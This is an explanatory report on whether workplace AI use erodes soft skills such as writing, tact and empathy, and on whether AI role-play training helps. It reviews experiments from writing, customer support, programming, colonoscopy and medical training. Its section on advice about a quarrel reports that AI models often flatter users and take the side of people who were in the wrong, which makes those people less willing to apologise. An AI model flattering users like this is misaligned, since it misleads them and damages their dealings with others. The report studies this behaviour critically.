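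Even a well-designed test can be misread, because slower learning and skill erosion can both leave the AI group with lower scores than the other group. Suppose both groups score 60 at the start. If the AI group later scores 65 and the other group 70, AI has slowed learning, but nobody's skill has eroded. If the AI group falls to 55 while the other stays at 60, AI has eroded skill. In most experiments so far, participants learned something new in a single session, so these experiments are much better at detecting slower learning than erosion. To test for erosion, researchers would need some skilled people to give up AI for months as a comparison group, and few employers would agree to that.

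### Writing

The most relevant experiments on writing are in *Coach not crutch*, by Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025). In one, 2,238 adults tried to improve a badly written cover letter and then took a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. Some, chosen at random, practised on a second letter with an AI tool that rewrote text according to those principles. Others practised alone or not at all. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI.

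People who had practised with AI scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those who had practised alone, so the average person in the AI group did better than about 65% of the other group. A day later the gap was 0.41. The AI group did better even though they typed only about a quarter as much during practice. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% expected people to learn more by practising alone than by practising with AI.

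Another of the experiments suggests why they were wrong. Participants who only read a letter that AI had rewritten did as well on the test as those who had used the tool, so the benefit seems to come from seeing a good example. Practicing with AI also worked better than personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience, though only by 0.20 standard deviations.

These results support the idea that workers can learn from AI drafts. They also give some reason to doubt the lost-practice argument, because people who had practised alone did no better on the test a day later than people who hadn't practised. If practising alone teaches so little, a worker who stops writing may not lose much. But the practice lasted about four minutes and nobody replied to the letters, whereas someone who has written difficult emails for ten years has had many replies to learn from.

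The size of the advantage also depends on who judges the letters. GPT-4o, an AI model, scored them on the same five principles that the tool applied, which favours people who had just watched the tool apply them. When human judges chose which of two applicants they would rather interview, they picked people from the AI group 54% of the time and people who had practised alone 50% of the time. By this measure, AI practice was no better than the editors' feedback. The principles are about clarity, such as keeping things short and making it easy to respond. A cover letter also goes to a stranger who isn't angry with the writer, so the test is weak evidence about tact.

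In a smaller experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. A week later, all of them wrote another essay on the topic without AI or notes, and took a test of facts and concepts. Those who had been allowed AI wrote more clearly, kept more closely to the question, and scored about 5 percentage points higher on the test.

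About a third of the students who used AI mainly had it draft their essays. Their first essays were better, but the improvement had disappeared a week later. About half of the AI users mainly had it explain things, and their later essays tended to be better. The students chose how to use AI, so the second group may have been more eager to learn.

Neither experiment covers everything involved in writing an email to a colleague. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a study of how students use AI for professional messages, includes a model of how people write such messages unaided. In this model, the writer drafts the message and checks whether the tone suits the relationship. If it doesn't, she looks for help, perhaps in an email she received and kept, and tries again. When the reply comes, she gains a little confidence.

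An AI draft can replace the old email as an example, and may well be a better one. The check on tone is harder to replace, because the AI has only what she tells it about the relationship. If she still checks the tone herself, she keeps the part of the exercise that has most to do with people. The cover letter experiments involved no relationship to consider, so they can't show what happens when someone stops making that check.

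### Customer conversations

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers months of work by 5,172 customer support agents for a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The agents dealt with real customers, some of them angry. During typed chats, the assistant, an early tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more.

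Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the software broke down, for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, agents still worked faster without its suggestions than they had before getting the tool. Agents who had used it for only a month before an outage were not much faster, but those who had used it for three months were, which suggests that they had been learning from it as they worked.

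The gains during outages were largest among agents who had followed the suggestions most closely, while agents who usually ignored them showed no improvement. Under the lost-practice argument, using the AI's words weakens an agent's own ability, so the closest followers should have struggled most when the suggestions stopped.

This is probably because agents saw how customers reacted. An agent who would never have thought to open with sympathy, or to sum up the problem before solving it, could try it at the AI's suggestion and see within a minute whether the customer calmed down. Although a reply to an AI-written email is mostly feedback on the AI's choices, an agent who sees those choices work several times a day can start to make them herself.

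The outage evidence has two weaknesses. First, outages were rare and didn't happen at random, so they may have coincided with easier chats. The estimated time savings were slightly larger during outages than when the tool was working, which is suspicious. Second, the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted. An agent may finish sooner because she has learned to calm people down, because she has learned where to find the answer, or because she has become curt. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often, but those results come from the whole period with the tool, when AI was suggesting many of the words.

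The best agents are a more worrying case. The quality of their conversations fell slightly once they had the tool, yet they increasingly followed its suggestions. This drop came while they had AI, so it doesn't show that they had lost any ability. But any loss of skill would probably show up first among these agents, who had the most to lose and the least to learn from AI.

Newer tools also improve results while agents are using them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that agents with AI finished chats sooner and received higher customer ratings, with the largest rating gains among weaker agents. Whether agents learn as much from these tools may depend on how much of the work they still do. Agents with the early tool followed fewer than half of its suggestions and otherwise wrote their own replies. An agent who approves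 complete replies all day may read them less carefully.

### Advice about a quarrel

AI models often agree with or flatter users more than they should, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the worker whose colleague missed a deadline asks a chatbot about his behaviour, and it tells her she has every right to be furious. She may still know how to make up with him but no longer see why she should.

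*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common AI flattery is and how it affects people. The researchers gave 11 AI models descriptions of disputes from an online forum whose members had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong. On average, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. The models tested included GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced, so current models may flatter less.

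Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments that randomly assigned participants to get a flattering or a critical reply. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind. Those who got a flattering reply rated their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour lower than those who got a critical one, by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot, and the difference was 10%. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattery.

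These are large effects for a single conversation, but they are effects on people's willingness to apologise rather than their skill at it. Half of the people who got flattery still apologised, and the published results don't show whether their apologies were any worse. To test the skill, researchers would have to ask everyone to apologise, whether they wanted to or not, and have the apologies scored.

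It is also unclear how much of the difference came from flattery. The critical AI told people they were wrong, which may have made them more willing to apologise than no advice would have. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the earlier study, compared flattering AI with a neutral version that presented several points of view. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a conversation with the flattering AI didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This makes the earlier results on flattery less alarming but doesn't disprove them. Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement, so a comparison with neutral AI may understate the effect of flattery.

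Being less willing to make up with colleagues could still weaken the skill over time, because people who stop doing it get no practice. The longest experiment offers only slight support for this. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those who used a flattering version were a little less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the flattering AI were more likely to feel they had discussed the problem enough. At work, someone who feels that way might never raise the problem with the colleague who caused it.

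AI can give advice without flattering people, and a critical chatbot might well make them more willing to apologise. But when 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which, 55% most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

### Collaboration

Collaboration is one of the three skills in the General Assembly finding, but none of the studies cited here tests how using AI affects people's ability to collaborate without it. Contractor and Reyes cite only three studies that deal directly with learning in work settings, and these concern customer support, programming and endoscopy. The Procter & Gamble experiment involved teams, but it scored the proposals they produced, not how well people who had got used to AI later worked together without it. Other studies may have tested this.

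Researchers could run such a test by giving each of four people part of the information needed to choose a supplier, taking away their AI, and seeing whether the group puts the parts together. Because one difficult person can spoil a group's result, they would have to move people between groups and see whose groups repeatedly do well. They would also have to compare people who had spent the previous few months working with AI with people who hadn't, which is probably why the experiment is harder to run than one on cover letters.

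### Programmers and endoscopists

The clearest experimental evidence that AI can get in the way of learning comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well software engineers learned an unfamiliar package of Python code. There were 52 engineers, most of them junior, according to Anthropic's account of the study. They had 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code if asked. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, that group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the coding tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference could have been due to chance.

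The averages conceal large differences in how people used the assistant.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
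| Asked only about concepts and solved the problems themselves | 7 | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows average about 33%, and the twelve in the last three average about 69%, slightly more than the engineers who had no AI. On these figures, the lower-scoring half accounts for the group's entire shortfall. But both halves are tiny samples, and better programmers may ask better questions. The quiz also tested what the engineers had picked up in the previous hour about a package they had never known, so they couldn't have lost the ability to use it. The result is therefore more relevant to the worry that juniors never learn a skill than to the worry that existing skills erode.

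The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study of colonoscopy that is usually cited as evidence that experts' skills erode when they use AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced it and some in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of those after.

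*Human Resources Director* describes the fall in the Polish study as a 6% drop, but it was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The same article quotes Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi, a professor of information science, as saying that in many cases a lost skill can't be redeveloped. The Polish study can't support that claim, because it followed the doctors for only three months after AI arrived and didn't test whether they recovered. It also didn't assign AI at random, so the patients whom doctors examined without AI after it arrived may have differed from those they examined before.

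A newer study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The gain that remained almost disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, because some of those who found the fewest polyps did only a few procedures in the last phase, which raised the average for that phase.

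The Norwegian study doesn't entirely rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95% range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure, for adenomas, was 0.69. A fall that large is hard to reconcile with the Norwegian results, but a smaller one is possible. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors.

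### How far the analogies go

Colonoscopy is a useful comparison because the doctors already had the skill and used AI in their real work. It also shows how a skill might weaken even when people still do the task themselves. A doctor who expects the screen to mark growths may look less carefully, just as a worker whose software flags rude sentences may stop rereading her emails for tone.

But the worker also deals with people face to face, where she still has to notice without AI's help when someone has stopped listening. That practice should protect her ability to read people more than her ability to write to them.

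Mistakes are easier to notice in programming than in soft skills. The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suggests that they learned by fixing them. A programmer knows at once if code doesn't run, but someone who sends a tactless email may just get a short reply, or none, and never find out why. So a worker probably learns less from writing each of her own emails than a programmer learns from writing her own code, and gives up less learning by letting AI do it.

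Tact has no single right answer, which limits what people can learn about it from AI. Most employers would recognize a clear cover letter, so people can copy a good one with some confidence. But an apology that works on one colleague may annoy another who would rather forget the matter. Someone who learns one tactful formula from AI and uses it on everybody may write better emails without getting much better at dealing with people.

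### What separates learning from loss

People don't always learn less when AI does the work for them. The coding results mostly show less learning in that case, as do the results for students who had AI draft their essays. But people who only read an AI-written cover letter learned as much as those who had used the tool, and the support agents who relied most on AI's suggestions improved most when working without them.

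A better explanation is that people learn from AI's work when they pay attention to why it is good and then have to produce something similar themselves. The participants in the cover letter experiments had just had a lesson on what makes a letter good, so they knew what to look for in the example. The support agents could see how each customer reacted. The two engineers who scored 86% had AI write their code, as the delegators did, but then asked questions until they understood it. Someone who sends an AI draft because it looks fine doesn't study why it is good or practice writing one.

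Trying the task first may help too. Lira and colleagues mention research, apparently on mathematics, in which people learned more if they tried a problem before using AI than if they used AI first. This could plausibly apply to a difficult email, because a worker who has written her own version can see that the AI left out her sarcastic sentence, and may ask herself why she wanted it there. If she starts with the AI's draft, she doesn't find out what she would have got wrong. But the cover letter experiments don't show how well people learn from an example without trying first, because everyone in them had attempted a letter before the lesson.

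The evidence on different ways of using AI is weaker than the evidence on AI use as a whole, because people mostly chose for themselves how to use it. For example, a support agent who follows suggestions closely may take advice well in general. The main exception is the comparison between reading an example and using the tool, where researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other.

Conditions at work are also less favourable to learning than those in most of the experiments, since office workers usually have deadlines and are not tested on what they have learned. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure could reduce the benefits they found. The engineers knew they would be quizzed, but the researchers also encouraged them to work as fast as possible, and at least half of those who had AI write or fix their code asked for little explanation.

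This makes it harder for large firms to check AI's effect on skills by comparing heavy users with light ones. Software usually records how often someone uses AI, but not whether they study its drafts. If half of the heavy users were learning from AI and the other half were losing skill, their average could match the light users', and the firm would conclude that AI makes no difference.

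## Whether training can protect soft skills

People can learn from AI when they have time to study what it writes and then have to do the task themselves. Ordinary office work rarely allows for that, but a training course can. Lagonsin reports that 57% of the leaders General Assembly surveyed expect demand for AI training tailored to particular jobs to grow, and 55% expect more hands-on training.

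Neither kind has to involve soft skills. An accountant could spend two days practising with AI on real invoices without speaking to anyone. But according to Daniele Grassi, whose company sells training, firms increasingly want to teach AI and soft skills together. Grassi says training is giving staff more chances to practise judgement and collaboration while they use AI, with feedback as they go.

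### A practice conversation about a missed deadline

Software for this kind of practice already exists. *Rehearsal* (2023) describes a system in which people argue with a simulated opponent. They first watch a short video on a theory that classifies statements in a dispute as appeals to interests, rights or power. At each turn, the software comments on their reply and suggests alternatives.

For the worker whose colleague missed a deadline and left her to explain it to a client, a course built on this model might go as follows:

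1. Without AI, she writes down what she wants from the conversation and how she would open it.
2. She describes the colleague to the software, including that he gets defensive. The AI plays him and says that nobody told him the date mattered.
3. She answers that missing it was unprofessional. The software points out that he has stopped explaining himself since she accused him, and suggests asking what held him up.
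4. She tries that part again in her own words.
5. She has the conversation with another person on the course, without AI, and someone scores it by a fixed standard.

A worker who only repeated the software's suggestion would be practising little besides delivery. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of AI role-play for community health workers in rural India, similarly warns about systems that supply lines to say. It recommends feedback that describes what happened in the exchange, because "be empathetic" is too vague to act on and a verdict would claim too much. The AI has no information about the wider situation, such as what is going on in a stranger's household or whether a colleague's father is in hospital.

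The course could also cover AI use by having her ask a chatbot about the same quarrel, notice whether it simply takes her side, and compare its draft email with her own.

A role-play exercise should be more convincing if users can describe their own colleagues. In *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025), people who had already had communication training valued role-play but said that ready-made scenarios could feel sterile, so the researchers let users write their own. The study collected managers' opinions of the software but didn't test whether it improved their skills.

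### Why course completions can't show whether training works

Many firms would struggle to tell whether such a course had worked. In the General Assembly survey, 36% of leaders still count course completions among their leading measures of success, and 26% find it a major challenge to distinguish completing an AI course from being competent. Tact is probably harder to judge than competence with AI, since a tester can at least check whether a spreadsheet is right.

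A firm that looks only at course completion rates can't detect erosion of soft skills or show that training reversed it. If 200 people start a course on difficult conversations and 190 finish, the completion rate is 95% whether their average score on an unaided test rises from 60 to 70 or falls from 60 to 55.

Measuring improvement requires a test before the course as well as one at the end. Even then, a rise in scores could have causes other than the course. People do better on a test they have seen before, and managers tend to send staff on a course just after the staff have handled something badly, when many would have done better next time anyway.

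A large firm could solve most of this by testing all 200 people, choosing half at random to take the course now, and testing everybody again six months later, before the rest take it. If scores fell from 60 to 57 in the waiting group and rose to 66 in the trained group, skills would have slipped by 3 points without training, and the course would have raised scores by 9 points compared with no training. With 100 people in each group, the firm would have about an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the size of the benefit from practising cover letters with AI. The comparison wouldn't show whether AI had caused the slip.

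Business results are a poor measure of soft skills, although 47% of leaders put measures such as revenue growth or profit among their top three. A manager who settles a quarrel well may prevent a resignation, but the quarterly accounts would not show it. Leaders still have good reason to try to show a link between training and business results. Among those who said their learning strategy was fully tied to documented business priorities, 23% expected a significant budget increase, compared with 11% of the others. Grassi also wants firms to measure changes in behaviour and skill, not just course completions.

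### What advisers recommend

Four remedies come up repeatedly: practice conversations with AI, protected time with senior colleagues, rules about which tasks people do themselves, and skill demonstrations in hiring. Gartner's *CHROs Must Accelerate Learning and Development* (2026) recommends practice simulators, lasting access to experienced colleagues, and forums where juniors can learn from each other. Its advice is for early-career staff and mainly concerns judgement and critical thinking.

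SHRM, a professional association for HR staff, published *HR Can Lead the Charge Against AI-Fueled Competency Decline* in June 2026. It recommends protecting the tasks from which people learn, telling staff when they should and shouldn't use AI, and having managers give feedback on practice. It also advises employers to have job candidates demonstrate their skills, for instance in a simulation or by defending their past work aloud.

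RedThread mostly describes what learning leaders are doing. Tilo reports its finding that they are "deliberately building" the expertise AI may erode and moving learning into the tools and working relationships that employees already have.

All three organisations stand to gain if HR departments treat skill erosion as their problem to solve. Gartner sells advice to HR leaders, SHRM sells memberships and credentials, and RedThread Research describes itself as a "research and advisory firm" in *Learning and Development Leaders Are Using AI to Rebuild Their Function* (2026). Neither Gartner nor SHRM cites a trial showing that its advice preserves soft skills.

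Some of the advice is still sensible. Protected mentoring would replace the contact that juniors lose when they ask a chatbot, and the study of software engineers in two buildings suggests that people who sit near their team get more feedback. But a formal monthly meeting may not replace much of that contact. The analyst didn't know to ask whether a client hates surprises, so she would probably learn more by sitting in on client calls.

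Rules about AI use are harder to judge. A firm could tell staff to write the first draft of any message about a conflict themselves and use AI only to check it. This would preserve some practice, but managers couldn't easily enforce it. In the cover letter experiments, people who practised alone learned very little, so the rule would probably work better if somebody commented on the drafts.

Skill demonstrations in hiring help an employer choose people, but they don't prevent those people's skills from declining later. SHRM's argument for them rests partly on a survey in which nearly three in five American workers said they had worked with someone hired for skills that the person later didn't seem to have. The survey recorded opinions about colleagues and covered skills in general. If a firm kept the scores from its demonstrations and repeated the test two years later, it would have a baseline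 for comparison, which most employers now lack.

### Trials of practice with AI

The evidence for practice conversations is much stronger. The largest recent trial is reported in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026). In it, 968 American adults each held three four-minute text chats with an AI that played somebody in trouble, such as a person passed over for promotion. Participants were randomly assigned to get personal feedback from an AI coach after the first and second chats, short videos by a human expert, both, or neither.

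| Help between chats | Gain in empathy score compared with no help (standard deviations) | Share who clearly improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The coached group asked more questions, acknowledged feelings more often and gave less unwanted advice. They rarely copied the coach's suggested sentences. The average gain is large for a session of about 20 minutes, but nearly four in five people with the AI coach didn't improve by more than measurement error could explain. The two videos, which last 92 seconds in total, produced more than half as much gain as the coach, so an employer might reasonably start with those.

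The scores may overstate the gain from coaching, because the same AI model, GPT-4o, gave the feedback and marked the chats on the same six behaviours. Kumar and colleagues checked this by asking 150 other people to choose between pairs of chats. These people generally preferred the ones the AI had scored higher. The researchers say an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to people's choices implies closer to 58% for a gain of that size, where 50% would be chance.

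Participants judged their own skills very poorly. After their chats, 87% said they had shown quite a bit or very much that they understood the other person, but the AI rated only 9% as having done so effectively. People who rated themselves highly scored hardly any better than people who didn't. A firm would therefore gain very little by replacing completion counts with a questionnaire asking staff how much they had learned.

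Self-ratings are also the main weakness of the trial on negotiation. Duddu, Min and colleagues (*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, 2025) randomly assigned 267 people to prepare with a specialised AI coach, ordinary ChatGPT or a written handbook. The coach reduced fear the most, though its advantage over ChatGPT was small (0.23 standard deviations). The handbook was easier to use and left people feeling more in control. In interviews, participants liked being able to reread all of the handbook's advice, while the AI gave advice in pieces.

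Nobody in that trial went on to negotiate with a boss, so it doesn't show who would have negotiated best. Reducing fear could still matter for soft skills. The worker who put off her email for two days may already have known what to say, and if a rehearsal gets her to talk to her colleague, she also gets some real practice.

### Practice without feedback

Staff who practise with a chatbot that plays angry customers may not benefit if they get no other help. In Kumar and colleagues' trial, people who had three conversations without any help barely changed. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) tested this more directly with 94 novice counsellors, who all practised for 20 minutes with an AI patient. A randomly chosen half could also read AI feedback on their replies. That half improved at some basic skills, such as asking questions, when they later talked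 to another AI patient. The counsellors without feedback did not improve and showed less empathy than before.

Like the cover letter experiments, this suggests that the practice workers lose to AI may be less valuable than the lost-practice argument assumes. But a colleague, unlike a simulated patient, may give a worker some feedback by staying cool towards them for a week after a conversation goes badly.

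Collaboration has had less attention than empathy. *FaciliTrain* (2026) describes software that teaches people to lead group discussions, using three AI characters who talk about immigration. Its controlled pilot had 12 participants, six with AI feedback and six without, which is too few to distinguish anything but a very large effect from chance. In an earlier round of testing, participants objected that there was no single right way to lead a discussion, so the designers stopped accepting only one answer.

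### Whether the gains appear with real people

Someone who gets better at talking to an AI may just have learned what the AI responds to. A few trials have tested how participants deal with other people afterwards, and most of the results are encouraging.

The evaluation of *Rehearsal* is the closest to the General Assembly finding because it tested conflict resolution. Forty people either practised with the system or studied lecture material on the same theory, then had a dispute with a real person working with the researchers. Those who had practised gave about two-thirds fewer replies that escalate a conflict, and twice as many cooperative ones, than those who had studied the lecture material. The trial was small and the dispute was staged, but participants had no AI to help them during it.

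Most of the other evidence comes from medicine, because medical schools already use actors to test how students talk to patients. In *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), 51 clinicians and students talked by video to an actor playing a cancer patient. A random half then spent 30 minutes practising with an AI patient that gave feedback, while the others spent that time reading about the same skills. Everyone then talked to an actor again.

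On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI group's average score rose from 0.52 to 0.67, and the readers' rose from 0.59 to 0.65. Four of the five raters worked from recordings and didn't know who had trained with AI or which conversation came first, which makes the scores fairly trustworthy. But the AI group started lower and finished almost level with the readers, so some of its larger gain could be a recovery from a bad first conversation.

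*Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026), a longer trial, found no clear benefit from practising with an AI patient. The trial followed 50 medical students in the United Kingdom. For three months, 22 of them used the AI patient in addition to their normal teaching and were told to complete at least ten sessions of 20 minutes or more. Their scores on a communication test marked by examiners rose by about 11 points over the year, compared with 6 for the other students.

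That difference could easily be due to chance. The estimated extra gain was 4.4 points, with a 95% range from about −14 to 22, so the AI might have done harm, had no effect or helped a great deal. That range suggests the trial could reliably have detected only an extra gain of about 26 points or more, which is more than twice what the AI group gained in total. Wang and colleagues also describe the AI patient as fairly predictable, with a limited emotional range. Later versions of the software added a tool that evaluates the student's performance, so students in this trial may have had less feedback from the software than people in the more successful trials.

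Practice with simulated people had some success before today's chatbots. *A scoping review on the use of virtual patients for enhancing empathy* includes a 2019 study of 206 medical students. Those who used a virtual-human program communicated with more empathy in a clinical exam than a control group did.

### AI partners compared with human ones

Reading is a fairly weak comparison, and an employer may also want to know whether AI practice is as good as practice with a person. Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025) compared an AI patient with human actors for teaching medical students to talk to patients. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the 378 students said that both had improved their communication, but rated the improvement lower with AI. These are again self-ratings, so they may reflect which session students enjoyed more than how much they learned. Wang and colleagues also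 cite a trial by a different team, in which 56 students took a structured clinical exam. Those who had trained with AI patients averaged 87, compared with 74 for those who had done conventional role-play.

The comparison may depend on the skill. *Artificial intelligence for affective-domain development in healthcare professions education*, a review of studies of AI training tools, found that the tools were most useful for rehearsal and structured feedback, and that the evidence on empathy was less convincing. In one study, nursing students found it hard to feel a connection with a patient whose voice sounded robotic. Kumar and colleagues avoided that problem by using text, but a text chat can't teach people to notice when a colleague has gone quiet.

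AI is cheaper than hiring actors, who can see only one student at a time. Most office workers will therefore never practise with an actor, and their realistic alternatives to an AI partner are a colleague on the same course or no practice at all. Practising with a colleague takes little more than time, and it also helps the two people get to know each other, which a chatbot can't offer.

### Whether training lasts and prevents erosion

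None of these trials shows that the gains last. Kumar and colleagues tested people within the same 20-minute session, and Haut and colleagues on the same day. In Wang and colleagues' trial, students used AI for three months but took the final exam at the end of that period, not some time later. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) followed 25 psychotherapy students through five weeks of a real course, but it compared ways of reviewing a practice conversation rather than training with no training. It also notes that few studies have tried AI role-play in real classrooms.

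The trials also tested whether training improves a skill, which is slightly different from protecting it. Their participants were mostly students, novices or members of the public. To test protection, researchers would need to give regular practice to some experienced staff who use AI heavily and see whether the others' skills decline. If they didn't, the training might still be worthwhile, but it wouldn't have protected anyone's skills from AI. Practice would probably help people who had lost skill through lack of it, though one session a year seems unlikely to make up for having AI draft their messages every day.

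Regular practice takes time, which many employees don't have. Tilo (2026), in *Is your organisation at risk of 'experience debt' from AI?*, describes a survey by the HR software vendor Dayforce of nearly 7,000 people in six countries. Half said their employer expected them to develop new skills with no reduction in workload, and only 27% said they had enough time to do so during working hours. 40% expect to get more work if AI saves them time.

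A short daily exercise might avoid this problem. *We Are Tired of Explaining* proposes testing a programme in which health workers phone an AI every day for a week or two, have a five-minute practice conversation, and get immediate feedback. The programme would take at most about 70 minutes in total and would pay workers a small sum for each session, because they could otherwise spend that time earning.
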